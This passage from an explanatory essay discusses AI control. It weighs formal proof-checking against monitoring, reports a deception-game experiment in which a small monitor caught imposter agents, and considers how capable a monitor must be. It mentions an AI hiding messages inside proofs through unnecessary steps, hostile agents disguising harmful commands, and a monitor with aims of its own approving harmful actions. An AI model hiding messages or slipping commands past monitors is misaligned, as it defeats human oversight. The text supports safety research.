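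An AI is still useful because finding the proof is much harder than checking it. Armstrong warned that an AI could hide messages in a correct proof by adding unnecessary steps. Software can prevent people from seeing such messages by checking the proof, reporting "proved", and deleting the text. The untrusted AI can withhold a proof, but it can't make a sound checker accept an invalid one. An entrant suggested using several different checkers in case one had a bug.

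This arrangement is much less risky than monitoring. People can trust a "yes" without trusting the AI that found the proof. They learn little if they don't get a "yes", because the theorem may be false or too hard to prove, or the AI may prefer not to prove it.

Proof-checking is a safer use of a yes/no answer than monitoring, but it can't replace monitoring for actions that require judgement, because few questions about agents can be stated formally. Nobody can write a complete formal definition of "this email reveals something confidential". Where developers can state a rule exactly, such as "write only to this folder", ordinary software can enforce it without a monitor. Even a valid proof can rest on false assumptions, since an engineer can prove that a bridge will hold under certain equations when the ground may be softer than the equations assume.

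### How capable the monitor has to be

Most of the jobs in the contest are worthwhile only if the oracle can answer better than the people asking. For example, stock tips from an AI that does worse than the market are not useful. A monitor can be useful even if it is less capable than both the agent and the developers, because it can read every action. Reading a million actions a month at five seconds each would take about 1,389 hours, the full-time work of nearly nine people.

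The monitor's ability doesn't affect the advantages of a fixed question, a two-way decision and reversible blocks, or the limit on harm when software simply drops whatever the monitor blocks.

The chess detector was a weaker monitor, with only 3 billion parameters, and it flagged the most damaging imposters on just 34% of their turns. Yet when one flag was enough to remove an agent for the rest of the game, the software removed the imposter in 89% of games, after seven group decisions on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the much larger model that played as the agents, missed 61% of imposters when the researchers asked it to judge discussions without special training, so its general ability did not make up for the lack of training on the task. But a monitor that needs several chances is of little use against an agent that can do serious harm with a single command.

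Catching a single well-disguised step may require a monitor at least as capable as the agent. A weaker monitor is much like the chess player with a doubtful adviser, because each command it reviews comes from a system that may be hostile and understands more than the monitor does. Miller and colleagues describe a variant in which the player chooses inputs to a mathematical function to get a high output. A hostile adviser can only waste a little time if the player can easily calculate the output, but if the player can only estimate it, the advice may be much better or much worse than it looks.

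Likewise, a weak monitor can safely approve an agent's command if it can work out the command's effects, even if the agent is far more capable. When it can't, its answer of "safe" becomes less trustworthy as the agent improves. A stronger monitor would understand more of the commands, but if it had aims of its own, it would also be better at choosing which harmful command to approve.
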